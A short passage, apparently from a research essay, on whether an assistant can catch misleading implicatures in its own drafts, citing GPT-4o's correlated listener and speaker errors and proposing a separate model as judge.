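An assistant could also check its draft before sending it, by listing what the user will infer and comparing the list with the log. This should help models that judge better than they write. But a model can make the same mistakes in both roles. On one set of questions with false assumptions, GPT-4o had also failed as a speaker on 97% of the items it misjudged as a listener, and checking its own answers would not have caught those failures. A separate model is a safer judge, especially if the assistant has had logic training,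 because an assistant that reads "some" literally would find nothing wrong with its own report.
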